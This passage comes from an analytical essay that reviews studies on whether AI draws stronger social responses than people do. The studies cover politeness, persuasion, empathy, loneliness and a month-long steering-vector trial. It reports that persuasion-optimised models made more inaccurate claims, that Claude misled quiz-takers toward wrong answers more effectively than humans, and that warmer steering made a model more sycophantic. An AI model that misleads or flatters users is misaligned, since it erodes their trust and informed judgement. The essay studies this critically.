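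Reeves and Nass explained such findings by evolution. For most of human history, only living creatures, and mainly people, behaved socially, so the brain had no need to check where a social cue came from. If so, the response should be the same in everyone and should not fade with experience. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, tested that prediction by repeating a 1994 politeness experiment as exactly as possible. A desktop computer taught each participant some facts about American culture, set a test, and then praised its own teaching. Participants rated its performance either on the same machine or on an identical one next door. People tend to be kinder when they give feedback to someone's face, so politeness would appear as higher ratings on the same machine.

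In 1994, with 10 people in each group, people gave average ratings of 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one. In Heyselaar's replication, with 132 people, both averages were 5.7. Heyselaar suggests that the original effect depended on novelty. In the early 1990s people used computers mostly for word processing and e-mail, and a machine that commented on their work would have surprised them.

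Heyselaar also suggests that people may now expect computers to share data and were therefore polite on both machines. The averages are consistent with this, because both groups scored about the same as the polite group in 1994. But the two studies' participants came from different countries and were born a generation apart, so the comparison is loose.

Other results are also mixed. Chiasson (2004) found little evidence that praise, team membership or politeness affected children. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* reports a near-replication of a 2019 experiment on chatbots that write in a conversational, human style. The style still made the chatbot feel more like a social presence, but the effects were generally smaller than in the original experiment.

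None of these computers could hold a conversation the way current language models do. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that the original experiments typically involved a single session with a machine that followed fixed rules and remembered nothing about the user. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the effect should still hold for language models, because they are a new technology and give richer social cues than a desktop computer.

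If novelty produces the response, it will fade as chatbots become ordinary, but if rich cues produce it, it should last. Heyselaar cites a study in which people rated a chatbot as less likeable and less intimate with each conversation over three weeks. By contrast, the heavy users whom Manoli and colleagues interviewed had mostly kept saying "please" and "thank you", and one said he would hesitate to delete ChatGPT because doing so would feel like killing it. But a sample of heavy users leaves out people who got bored and stopped.

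The idea that people respond socially to AI while knowing better also needs qualifying, because some users' beliefs may be consistent with their responses. About half of the Replika users in the interviews thought its human qualities were genuine, and in the survey 27% of Replika users believed AI was already sentient, compared with 9% of ChatGPT users.

### Four hard cases

An unusually patient human listener can draw a stronger response than an ordinary friend does, and so meets the first three conditions. But patience normally signals that someone cares and will help, and in a good friend that signal is accurate, as it is in a parent gull that brings more food. A con artist who listens just as patiently sends a false signal and so meets the fourth condition too. This suggests that the accuracy of the signal matters more than whether the listener is a human or a machine.

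Someone may prefer a chatbot because it gives better information than anyone they know. If their preference depends on the quality of the answers, it isn't a response to a supernormal stimulus. But motives are often mixed. A manager told Manoli and colleagues that ChatGPT helped when he was too embarrassed to admit that he didn't know something at work. He wanted the information, but he also wanted to avoid being judged. To separate these motives, a researcher would have to make the answers worse without changing the chatbot's manner, and see whether he kept asking.

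Another possibility is that people like a chatbot only while they think it is human. The chick in Ross-Smith's experiment didn't have to mistake the rod for a gull to peck at it, whereas a forged love letter works only on someone who believes it is genuine. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) found something between the two. Students exchanged answers to personal questions with an unseen partner, whose replies had been written in advance by either a person or a language model. When they believed the partner was human, they felt closer to the language model than to the real people.

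Kleinert and colleagues attribute this advantage to the greater self-disclosure in the language model's replies. The model was writing as invented students, so nobody had taken the risk that normally gives self-disclosure its meaning. This meets the fourth condition. Participants felt less close to their partner when told it was an AI, whether or not it was, but their closeness still grew during the conversation. Honest labelling would therefore weaken the response but not eliminate it.

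The idea is hardest to apply to a lonely user with no human alternative. A chick that has only a rod to peck at will peck at it, which doesn't show how the rod compares with a parent. Similarly, the hours this user spends with a chatbot can't show that they prefer it to people. Nearly all the Replika users interviewed said they would still prefer human relationships when circumstances allowed.

The benefit may also be real. One woman, whose visible disability had kept her at home for years, made a plan with her Replika for going out and then went out more. Another user, a divorced father, stopped looking for human dates as soon as he started using Replika. His case looks more like a preference for Replika over human partners, though he had already decided that romance was no longer realistic.

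### Three readings of the claim

The word "supernormal" could mean three different things when people apply it to AI, and each leads to different predictions.

On the **exaggerated cue** reading, AI supplies more of a particular cue, such as praise or self-disclosure, than people do. If an experimenter strengthens that cue beyond the human range, users should respond more strongly, at least up to a point, even in a single conversation and even if the answers get no better. On this reading, the man with the blood pressure tablets would have been less inclined to believe the assistant if it hadn't sympathized with him about his week.

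On the **unusual combination** reading, the pull comes from having all the cues in one place, and no single cue need be stronger than a good friend could provide. A fifteen-minute laboratory study would miss most of the effect, because nobody can notice in that time that a companion is always available. The effect should build up over weeks and shrink if the designers remove any one feature, such as availability at night. If the man's assistant had shut down at ten, he might have waited and asked the pharmacist. The effect should also be weaker for people who have several friends, since one may be patient, another free in the evenings and a third full of praise.

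On the **better service** reading, people use AI because it helps them more than the alternatives. If they learn that a system's answers have become worse, they should go elsewhere, however kind it is. Measures of their well-being should also improve as they use it more. This reading fails the fourth condition, so it doesn't support the comparison with the gulls. People may still misplace their trust, because someone who has had a year of good answers about recipes and train times may assume that the answers about medication are just as good.

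## Is AI more persuasive than people?

In typed conversations between strangers, current AI models change people's opinions more than other people do, even people who argue or raise money for a living. The best evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. The researchers, at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), preregistered all four experiments, publishing their plans before collecting any data.

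Whether this supports the comparison with the gull chicks depends on why AI wins.

### Laypeople, debaters and canvassers

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with a partner, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The partner was either a person or an AI model, and the researchers didn't tell participants which.

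A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic instead. Researchers call this an active control because the control group also does something. People's answers can change just because they see the same question again after chatting for 15 minutes. Subtracting the control group's change leaves the effect of the arguments.

Hackenburg and colleagues paid their human persuaders to win, whereas in many such comparisons the humans have little reason to try hard. The first group, random laypeople, earned £12 an hour, with a £10 bonus for the top tenth. The second group was the best performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants, and the third was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. These two groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000 and earned more per conversation the closer they came to the AI's results. The debaters also chose the ten proposals, had three weeks' notice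 and did about eight hours of paid research. The fourth group, canvassers from a British fundraising firm, earned £140 an hour and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
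| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI moved people by about 13 points. Of the participants who initially opposed their proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group. Even the most persuasive person in the first two experiments had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, while the AI models averaged 13.9.

### Slowing the AI down

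The second experiment tested ways to close the gap from both sides. First, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their old conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more factual claims. Their persuasive effect grew by only 1.0 point, which could be chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

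The researchers also tested the AI with its replies limited to about the length and speed of a human debater's. In the first experiment, a debater's reply had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. The restricted version wrote about 55 words and waited about 92 seconds. With these limits, the AI's estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

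Pace and length therefore seem to explain the AI's lead over experts, but probably not its whole lead over ordinary people. The coached debaters moved opinions by 9.7 points, about twice as much as the random laypeople. An AI that ties with the coached debaters at human speed should still beat laypeople by a wide margin, though the experiment did not test this directly.

Participants' ratings suggest what the restricted AI had lost. Its ratings for strength of argument and for how much people felt they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings for feeling understood and for enjoying the conversation fell by just under 7. But the restricted AI seemed 7.5 points more human. The unrestricted version therefore persuaded more people while seeming less human, which is hard to explain if its persuasiveness came from seeming human.

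Hackenburg and colleagues think differences in persuasiveness are explained by the number of claims a persuader makes. The unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After they adjusted for the number of claims, whether the persuader was a human or an AI made no reliable difference.

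This part of the evidence is a correlation, and the coached debaters fit it poorly. The number of claims they made rose by 54%, or about 1.6, which implies they were making between four and five per conversation. Yet they did as well as the restricted AI, which made 12. Perhaps each claim is more persuasive when a good debater makes it.

A logarithmic relation also means diminishing returns. If the number of claims explains the entire 4.2-point difference between the fast and slow versions of the AI, each doubling of that number adds about 2.6 points. The thirteenth claim would then add about 0.3 of a point and the thirty-eighth about 0.1. Like the chicks' pecking, persuasion increases with a stronger stimulus, but by less each time. Nobody knows how persuasive a hundred claims would be.

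### Why earlier studies found less

A year earlier, the evidence suggested that AI and people were about equally persuasive. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants. Language models were more persuasive than people by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. But five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old, and seven tested a single written message rather than a conversation. Testing a single message removes AI's speed advantage, because a person can take hours to write one.

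*AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) used an automated system to repeat the analysis and found the models more persuasive by 0.14 standard deviations. That figure is less reliable because the system accepted comparisons with messages that people hadn't written and included one study that didn't measure persuasion.

Two of the pooled studies used live conversation. In one, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person's opponent was either another participant or GPT-4, and some opponents received personal details such as the person's age, education and politics. When GPT-4 had those details, the odds that people would agree more with their opponent were 81% higher than with a human opponent who had no details. Without them, the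 increase was 22%, too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) report in *Author Correction* that they had miscalculated the comparison between the two versions of GPT-4. The corrected difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.07), so the experiment can't show that personal details made GPT-4 more persuasive, although many people read it as proof that they did.

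GPT-4's edge over laypeople in this experiment didn't come from writing more. Salvi and colleagues told the model to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and its human opponents wrote more than it did.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion with a quiz. Quiz takers were paid for correct answers, and human persuaders were paid for steering them to an assigned answer, which was sometimes wrong. Quiz takers followed the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5% of the time and human persuaders 59.9% of the time. The gap was wider for wrong answers (45.7% against 35.4%) than for right ones (88.6% against 85.1%). People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of questions right, compared with 62.4% when a human was steering them to wrong answers and 55.1% when Claude was. A second model, DeepSeek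 v3, was better than humans at misleading people but had no significant lead overall.

Claude's advantage over humans also shrank during the session, starting at about 13 points and falling by about one point with each question. Almost all of the decline came on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. Some quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the other one. Overall, they followed Claude 72.6% of the time before this happened and 60.5% afterwards. Quiz takers who did the same with a human showed no such drop. So people can learn to discount an AI they have seen get something wrong, at least when they know the answer themselves.

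Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude's wording helped, because it used more words of total certainty, such as "completely" and "totally". Such words would be a cue in the sense of the first premise, since certainty normally signals knowledge. But in the later experiments with debaters, the AI models used fewer of these words than people did, and adjusting for them left the AI's lead intact.

### More persuasive and less accurate

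Hackenburg and colleagues had instructed their AI models to persuade by giving information, so it is not surprising that information looked important. An earlier and larger study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), compared that strategy with others. They had 19 language models argue with 76,977 UK adults about 707 political issues, and randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies.

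Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best of the eight strategies. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks open questions and listens without judging, is probably the strategy closest to what a warm companion does, and it did worse than the plain instruction. In the later experiments, human persuaders who relied on stories, values or listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

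The methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. Fact-checks rated 81% of all claims as accurate. But for one version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% under the information prompt and 78% under the others. For GPT-4.5 in one experiment, it was 56% under the information prompt and 70% under the others. A newer release of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The researchers also trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies. In open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered accuracy by 2.2 points.

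False claims don't seem to be what persuades people, though. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it was no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the share of false claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. A likelier explanation for the false claims is that a model runs out of true ones when it has to produce many claims.

In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, the share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with false claims as with true ones, so a persuader has little reason to be accurate with such an audience.

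### From opinions to actions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can get people to act, which is different from changing their opinions. AI models talked to people about eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. In the second of two experiments, the conversation raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points over a control conversation. The study had no human persuaders, so it shows that AI can move people to act, but not that it does so better than a person would.

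The effects on petition signing had no detectable relation to the effects on opinion. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. With so few data points, a moderate relation could have gone undetected. Giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that combined every strategy. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, and raised signing mainly among those who already had. The number of claims may therefore explain how AI changes people's opinions, but not how it gets them to act.

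The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues compared how well AI and people could persuade participants to act. Participants talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and Claude by about 21 pence.

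This experiment didn't test a slowed-down AI, so we can't tell whether speed and length explain the threefold difference. Participants also rated Claude as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. A social explanation is more plausible for the donations than for the policy debates.

### How long it lasts and where it applies

Most of the effect faded within months. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 participants from the policy experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4, which left AI ahead by only 1.5 points. The follow-up to the donation experiment found no lasting effect from either. A single conversation seems to have little lasting effect. The effects might build up for someone who talks to an assistant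 every evening, but these experiments did not test this.

The participants were also paid volunteers who gave a stranger their attention for 15 minutes, and few people would give a campaign message that much time. All the conversations were typed, and results might differ in speech or face to face. The researchers disabled copying and pasting and prevented human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. These restrictions may have made the human persuaders slower than they would be in real life. Experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might have done better.

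The most important limit of the experiments for this subject is that nobody already knew their partner. The man with the blood pressure tablets has talked to his assistant for a year and may have known his pharmacist for ten. No persuader in the study had that kind of history with the person they were persuading, so the experiments don't show whether the assistant or the pharmacist would be more persuasive about the tablets.

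Evidence from outside the laboratory is limited. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI is more persuasive than experts in studies but argues that there is no sign of this in the real world. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings...*, reaches a similar view and points out that persuasion in a broad sense includes building relationships and capturing attention, which short debates don't measure.

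In one commercial trial, AI and human staff also performed about equally well. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a test that the company Javo ran of its own AI sales agent on 20 websites with staffed live chat. Of the visitors who chatted with the agent, 11.26% went on to buy, book or become a sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with human staff. The agent cost far less per conversation.

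### Information or a cue of expertise?

These results fit the "better service" reading of "supernormal" more easily than the other two. The evidence about opinions suggests that AI persuades mainly by giving more reasons than a person could type in the same time. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Someone who changes their mind after reading 37 relevant facts may be behaving sensibly. In that case the fourth condition for a supernormal stimulus is not met, because the cue still brings its benefit.

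A person who can produce 37 relevant facts in 15 minutes almost certainly knows the subject, so among people a dense, fluent stream of claims is a reliable sign of expertise. A language model can produce the same stream whether or not the claims are true. If people respond to the stream itself, then AI is exaggerating a social cue, though the cue is competence rather than warmth.

Some of the evidence supports this reply. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims (89% of the variation against 75%), and participants hardly noticed which claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people may have treated the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Their data can't distinguish this from the possibility that each claim persuades a little, or that more claims make it more likely that one of them convinces the person.

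At follow-up, AI had kept at least as large a share of its effect as human persuaders had. This is weak evidence against the idea that AI relies more on superficial impressions than people do, because opinions formed on such impressions tend to fade faster than those people have thought through.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying how informed the AI seems without varying how much it tells people about the question. Every participant would get the same 12 relevant claims. One group would also get another 25 relevant claims. A second group would get 25 irrelevant statistics that are true and equally fluent, such as the year a law passed or the size of a department's budget. A third would get plain filler of the same length. All the messages would arrive at the same speed.

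If people are persuaded by information, only the relevant claims should add to the effect, but if they are persuaded by the impression of expertise, the irrelevant statistics should work nearly as well. The AI could then answer a question on an unrelated subject, where the earlier facts don't help. People who had come to see the AI as an expert would probably have a new reason to accept that answer, while people who had only learned something about the proposal would not.

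The result would affect how to design a safer assistant. If irrelevant statistics persuade people, shorter and slower replies would protect users with little downside. If only relevant claims do, such replies would mostly leave users less informed, and it would be better to make the claims true.

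## Is AI more likeable than people?

AI does better than people on some measures of liking and worse on others. Readers rate its messages as more compassionate than messages from trained crisis-line volunteers. But when people can choose who comforts them, they choose a person somewhat more often than an AI. In a two-week trial, texting a stranger made students less lonely, while texting a chatbot did not.

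Studies of whether people like AI tend to measure one of four things: how compassionate a single message seems, how close people feel to a partner after a conversation, how much less lonely they become, or whether they form a lasting attachment. A high score on one measure can easily go with low scores on the others. For example, a well-written condolence card would seem compassionate but do little to create closeness, reduce loneliness, or build a lasting attachment.

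### How compassionate a message seems

Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, ran four experiments with 556 participants in total. Participants read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each followed by one reply from GPT-4 and one from a person. They rated the compassion of each reply from 1 to 5. In the first two experiments, the human replies came from the best five of ten writers recruited online. In the other two, they came from five volunteers at a Toronto crisis line.

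The AI scored higher in all four experiments. In the third, its replies averaged 4.08 and the volunteers' averaged 3.47. Its lead was 0.83 points among participants who didn't know who wrote each reply and 0.38 among those who saw labels.

A typed reply to an imaginary stranger is a poor test of a crisis volunteer's skill, though. These volunteers had trained to help people by telephone, and their expertise doesn't seem to have helped much in this format, since their replies did no better than those of the selected laypeople. The raters also weren't the people the replies were meant to comfort.

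Rubin, Perry and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of a label in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* by changing only a message's supposed author. The research included nine studies and more than 6,000 participants, according to Hebrew University's summary (2025). People rated an AI-written message as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a person had written it. Their ratings fell if they suspected that this person had used AI.

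The effect came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. This makes sense because "I feel awful for you" is partly a claim about the writer, and many people will doubt it when the writer is a machine. A clear summary of someone's problem is just as useful from a machine as from a person. People evidently take the source of a cue into account, which counts against a strong version of the first premise. But they discount the cue only partly, since AI kept a lead over the crisis volunteers even when the replies were labelled.

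Labels can also affect trust. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice as less empathic and less reliable when it was labelled as coming from AI, by just over a quarter of a standard deviation on both measures. Advice attributed to a human and an AI together was rated no better than advice attributed to AI alone. These are first impressions, so we can't tell whether the effect would last through a year of evening chats like those of the man with the blood pressure tablets.

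### Whose comfort people choose

In most of this research, the experimenter decides whether each person reads a message from a human or an AI, but Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let people choose in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. In their first study, 152 people imagined themselves in 20 painful situations, such as visiting their father and finding that he had died in his sleep. Each time, they picked a card from a deck marked "human" or one marked "AI", read a reply that really came from that source, and rated it.

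Participants picked the human deck 57% of the time, yet they rated the AI's replies 0.89 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought more effort had gone into them.

The size of the AI's lead depended on how good the human replies were. In the first two studies, undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies. The third study used stronger human replies collected by Ovsyannikova and colleagues. There, the AI's lead shrank to about 0.2 points, and the share of human choices rose to 62%.

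Neither 57% nor 62% is a strong preference, and over 20 rounds some people may have tried both decks out of curiosity. People rated only the replies they had chosen to read, so those who avoided AI rated few of its replies. But other studies have found a similar preference. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of the field by Ong and colleagues, concludes that people still prefer human empathy, in some cases even when they have to wait for it.

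Both decks in the card game were always available, which removes one of AI's main advantages. Outside the game, other people are often unavailable at 2 a.m.

The AI was the weaker stimulus when judged by choices, which are arguably better evidence than ratings for the comparison with the gull chicks. Ethologists measured what animals did, and picking a deck is more like pecking than rating a message is.

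### Closeness after one conversation

Kleinert and colleagues used pre-written exchanges to compare people and AI over a whole conversation. In the exchanges, 492 students answered eight questions that were either small talk or more personal, such as what they valued most in a friendship. The students then showed how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two overlapping circles, scored from 1 to 9. The bottom row of the table is calculated from averages Kleinert and colleagues report.

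| Questions and label | Closeness to human partner | Closeness to AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| Small talk, labelled human | 4.33 | 3.82 |
| Personal, labelled human | 3.85 | 4.48 |
| Personal, labelled AI | about 3.7 | about 3.7 |

There was no overall difference between the AI and the humans. The AI scored higher only on personal questions, where it disclosed more. The humans scored higher in small talk, though not reliably.

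The researchers did not instruct either the students who wrote the human replies or the AI to be likeable. They asked the students to answer each question within 90 seconds. The AI was PaLM 2, a Google model that is now several generations old. Neither partner could react to anything the participant wrote, so the experiment mostly tests self-disclosure and provides little evidence about how well AI listens.

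Labelling the partner as an AI lowered average closeness from 4.17 to 3.72. The paper's title states that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", which goes a little beyond the data. The AI's lead disappeared under the AI label, but the test of whether the label changed that lead was not significant (p = 0.155).

Szczuka, Mühl, Ebner and Dubé (2026), in *10 Questions to Fall in Love with A Chatbot*, showed 307 people ten answers from the dating profile of a possible partner, described as either a human or an AI. A language model had written all the answers. The label had no significant effect on closeness or romantic interest, which depended on how good and how human the answers seemed.

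One possible reason for the difference is that the students had to write as well as read. They wrote about 8% less when they thought their partner was an AI, and those who wrote less felt less close. The people reading dating profiles had nothing to write, so a label couldn't make them write less. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Rubin and colleagues found that labels affected how people judged the messages they received.

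Chance could also explain why the two results differ. Kleinert and colleagues found a small label effect, about a quarter of a standard deviation. If half of the 307 people saw each label, a study of that size would miss such an effect roughly four times in ten. The two results are therefore compatible with a label that slightly weakens closeness in both settings.

Kleinert and colleagues had also planned to measure trust, using a game in which participants could hand money to their partner. Nearly half handed over the maximum, which left too little variation to compare the groups. So the experiment can't show whether people who felt closer to the AI also trusted it more.

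One conversation with an AI doesn't win over everyone who knows it is an AI. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, recruited passers-by at places including fairs, shopping venues and a museum to chat with a Replika character called Jackie for 15 minutes. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated Jackie's potential to inspire or improve them at 3.3 on average, and its potential as a caring presence attuned to them at 2.6. Describing Jackie beforehand as having a mind and emotions raised the second score somewhat but not the first. The study had no human chat partner for comparison, but the low scores are a useful corrective to interviews with devoted users.

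### Relief from loneliness

Two sets of experiments on loneliness appear to disagree. De Freitas, who ran the first set with three colleagues and summarises it in the working paper on attachment, found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger. It worked better than watching YouTube or writing a journal, mainly because people felt heard. Each session brought relief over a week of daily use, but the relief didn't build up.

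*Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two weeks of daily contact made people less lonely. The researchers randomly assigned 296 first-term university students to one of three daily activities. One group texted another first-year student they didn't know. Another texted "Sam", a chatbot the researchers had designed to listen, validate feelings and check in as a caring friend would. The third wrote a one-sentence journal entry. All the students completed a standard loneliness questionnaire before the trial and on day 15.

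Only the students who had texted another student became less lonely. Chatting with Sam did no more for loneliness than writing a journal entry, although it left students in a less negative mood. According to the University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. However, students were more likely to respond in kind to a person, and Li suggests that AI companions don't give users the chance to offer support.

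The comparison wasn't perfectly even. De Freitas points out that the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. A fellow student may also lead to other friends, which would be a benefit of human contact rather than of the texting itself. First-year students also have plenty of people around them, and Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, thinks AI companions could still be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults.

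The two results are compatible because the researchers measured loneliness at different times. People feel better straight after talking to a chatbot, as Li told 404 Media, but they won't necessarily be less lonely a fortnight later. Folk's comparison of chatbots to "social junk food" is similar to Barrett's example of French fries.

Sam nearly meets the fourth condition for a supernormal stimulus, because it expressed empathy without reducing loneliness, as empathy normally does. But a supernormal stimulus must also draw a stronger response than the natural one, and Sam apparently didn't. After the trial ended, students who had texted a person were the most likely to keep up the habit.

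### A month with warmer and colder AI

Replika users' reports of how close they feel suggest that attachment to AI can be strong, but no trial has randomly assigned people to talk with either an AI or a person for months and compared their attachment. The largest controlled study of attachment, by Kirk and colleagues, compares AIs only with other AIs, but it precisely controls how much relationship-seeking behavior they show.

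The researchers controlled this with a steering vector. As a language model processes text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers, called activations, which pass through a stack of layers. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer. If the activations are h and the vector is v, the model continues with

h + λv

where λ is the dose. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. A positive λ makes it more relationship-seeking, and a negative λ makes it colder and more formal.

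To find v, Kirk and colleagues used about 16,000 pairs of replies to the same message, one relationship-seeking and one not. A training program adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and subtracting it made the other reply more likely. They applied the vector to Llama-3.1-70B, a model with publicly available weights.

The researchers steered the model instead of telling it to be warm or cold, because users can talk a model out of such instructions. When simulated users asked for a different manner partway through a conversation, models with written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25. In a preliminary study, 297 people found that the steered model became steadily more relationship-seeking as the dose rose, without becoming less coherent. Higher doses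 also made the model much more sycophantic, so some of their effects may come from extra agreement and flattery.

The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults and randomly assigned them to one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1). Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal topics, and the other half discussed UK policy. Half of all participants had a model that remembered earlier conversations. In a second trial, another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later. The researchers drew both groups from the same pool but didn't randomly assign people between the trials, so comparisons between the trials are weaker than comparisons between doses.

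The table shows how much higher the relationship-seeking models (positive doses) scored than the relationship-avoiding ones (negative doses). For daily or weekly ratings, it gives the average difference over the month.

| Measure, from 0 to 100 | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Engaging | 7.4 |
| Likeable | 5.4 |
| Helpful | 0.2 (not reliable) |
| Feeling understood by the AI | 10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 |
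| Reliance | 2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal things | 2.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |

People liked the warmer models more but did not find them more useful. Memory of past conversations made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the model.

The warmest model wasn't the most appealing. Engagement, attachment and interest in future AI companionship all peaked at a warmth dose of 0.5 and were lower at 1, the highest dose. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people can feel when a robot looks almost human. The trial tested only five doses, so the exact peak is uncertain.

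### Wanting and liking

Psychologists who study motivation distinguish liking, the pleasure something gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it or continue with it. The two normally go together but can separate, as when someone keeps opening an app that no longer amuses them. Kirk and colleagues looked for this separation by tracking how engaging and likeable people found the AI, as a measure of liking, and how sad they were when the week's conversations ended, as a measure of wanting.

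In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Roughly half of the change came from people finding the relationship-avoiding models more engaging, as their ratings rose by about 0.19 points a session while those of the relationship-seeking models fell by about 0.17.

By contrast, people's sadness at the end of the week about stopping talking to the AI rose by about 1.9 points a week on average. Their sense of being understood fell. Both changes were faster for the warmer models.

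The increase in sadness came mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, and it happened even with the coldest models. Some of it may have been sadness that a pleasant, paid study was ending. Because participants talked to the AI on a fixed schedule, the trial couldn't show whether anyone would have sought out more conversations.

Kirk and colleagues did include one test of behaviour. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The odds were about twice as high as after a single conversation, which suggests that politeness alone doesn't explain the goodbyes. Goodbyes were most common with moderately warm models but were also elevated with the coldest one, so warm and cold models didn't differ reliably overall.

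Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by how their liking and wanting had changed. Both rose in 45% of people and fell in 18%. Another 14% liked the AI more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependency. Random variation alone would put some people in that group, so the 23% is not a rate of dependency.

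The difference between doses is better evidence. The researchers estimate that one more person would fall into the last group for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When they compared emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking model to political conversations with a relationship-avoiding one, the estimate was one more person for every 11.

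A month of conversations produced no discernible gain in psychosocial health. Kirk and colleagues combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social connection into two scores, one for emotional and one for social health. Users of warm and cold models differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 in social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but a small average effect in either direction. The warm models did leave people in a slightly better mood after each conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month.

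People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. This was probably because the policy conversations helped a little and the emotional ones had no effect, judging by the people who had only one conversation. A model trained for therapy might do better.

### The third premise

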